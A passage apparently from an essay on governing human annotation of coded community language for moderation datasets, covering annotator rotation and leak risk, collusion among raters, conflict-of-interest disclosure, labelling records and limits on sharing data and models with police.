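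Rotation stops the same friends from always voting together, but bringing in new people makes leaks more likely. If each annotator independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 33 per cent with 20 people and 70 per cent with 60. A project can get much of the benefit by randomly reassigning the people it already has and showing each only some of the codes.

Outsiders who don't know the code can still check an insider's evidence, such as earlier posts, or consult someone with no connection to the first insider. The Oversight Board obtained two independent analyses of the drill lyrics. Doing this for every post would be too expensive, so projects should reserve it for labels with serious consequences. A sudden fall in flags on one topic is also a warning sign. In the Community Notes simulation, collusion cut the share of targeted notes that appeared from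 about 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. But projects can only spot a fall if they can tell which posts are about the topic, which is difficult when the code is secret.

If annotators disclosed their interests, the project would know whether any of them work for a campaign group, a platform or the police. Disclosure would reduce the privacy of insiders who speak the coded language, but an independent intermediary could protect it by telling the project only about relevant conflicts.

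Díaz and colleagues propose publishing a record of how a dataset was labelled. It would cover whose perspectives the project favoured or screened out, how individual answers became final labels, and whether annotators can withdraw their data. The record should also name the funder, the recruiting organisations and whoever had the final say, to help expose capture. Storing each person's labels under a pseudonym would let a later team remove the labels from one organisation's recruits and see how the results change. Díaz and colleagues warn that personal details can identify annotators. In a pool of two or three insiders, even an age and a neighbourhood might be enough, so some of the record may have to stay private.

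Limits on reuse protect the community but make the labels harder to check. The Chicago researchers refused to release their images and tweets because, as *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* explains, the users were already vulnerable to surveillance and criminalisation. SAFELab's *Ethics*, from the research group behind the project, states that it does not share datasets with law enforcement. Chang and colleagues left decisions about involving the police to violence prevention organisations. This keeps software developers from deciding alone, but gives more power to the kind of organisation that also chose the community experts. Any limits should cover trained models as well as labels, because police could use a classifier built from insiders' knowledge without seeing the original data.
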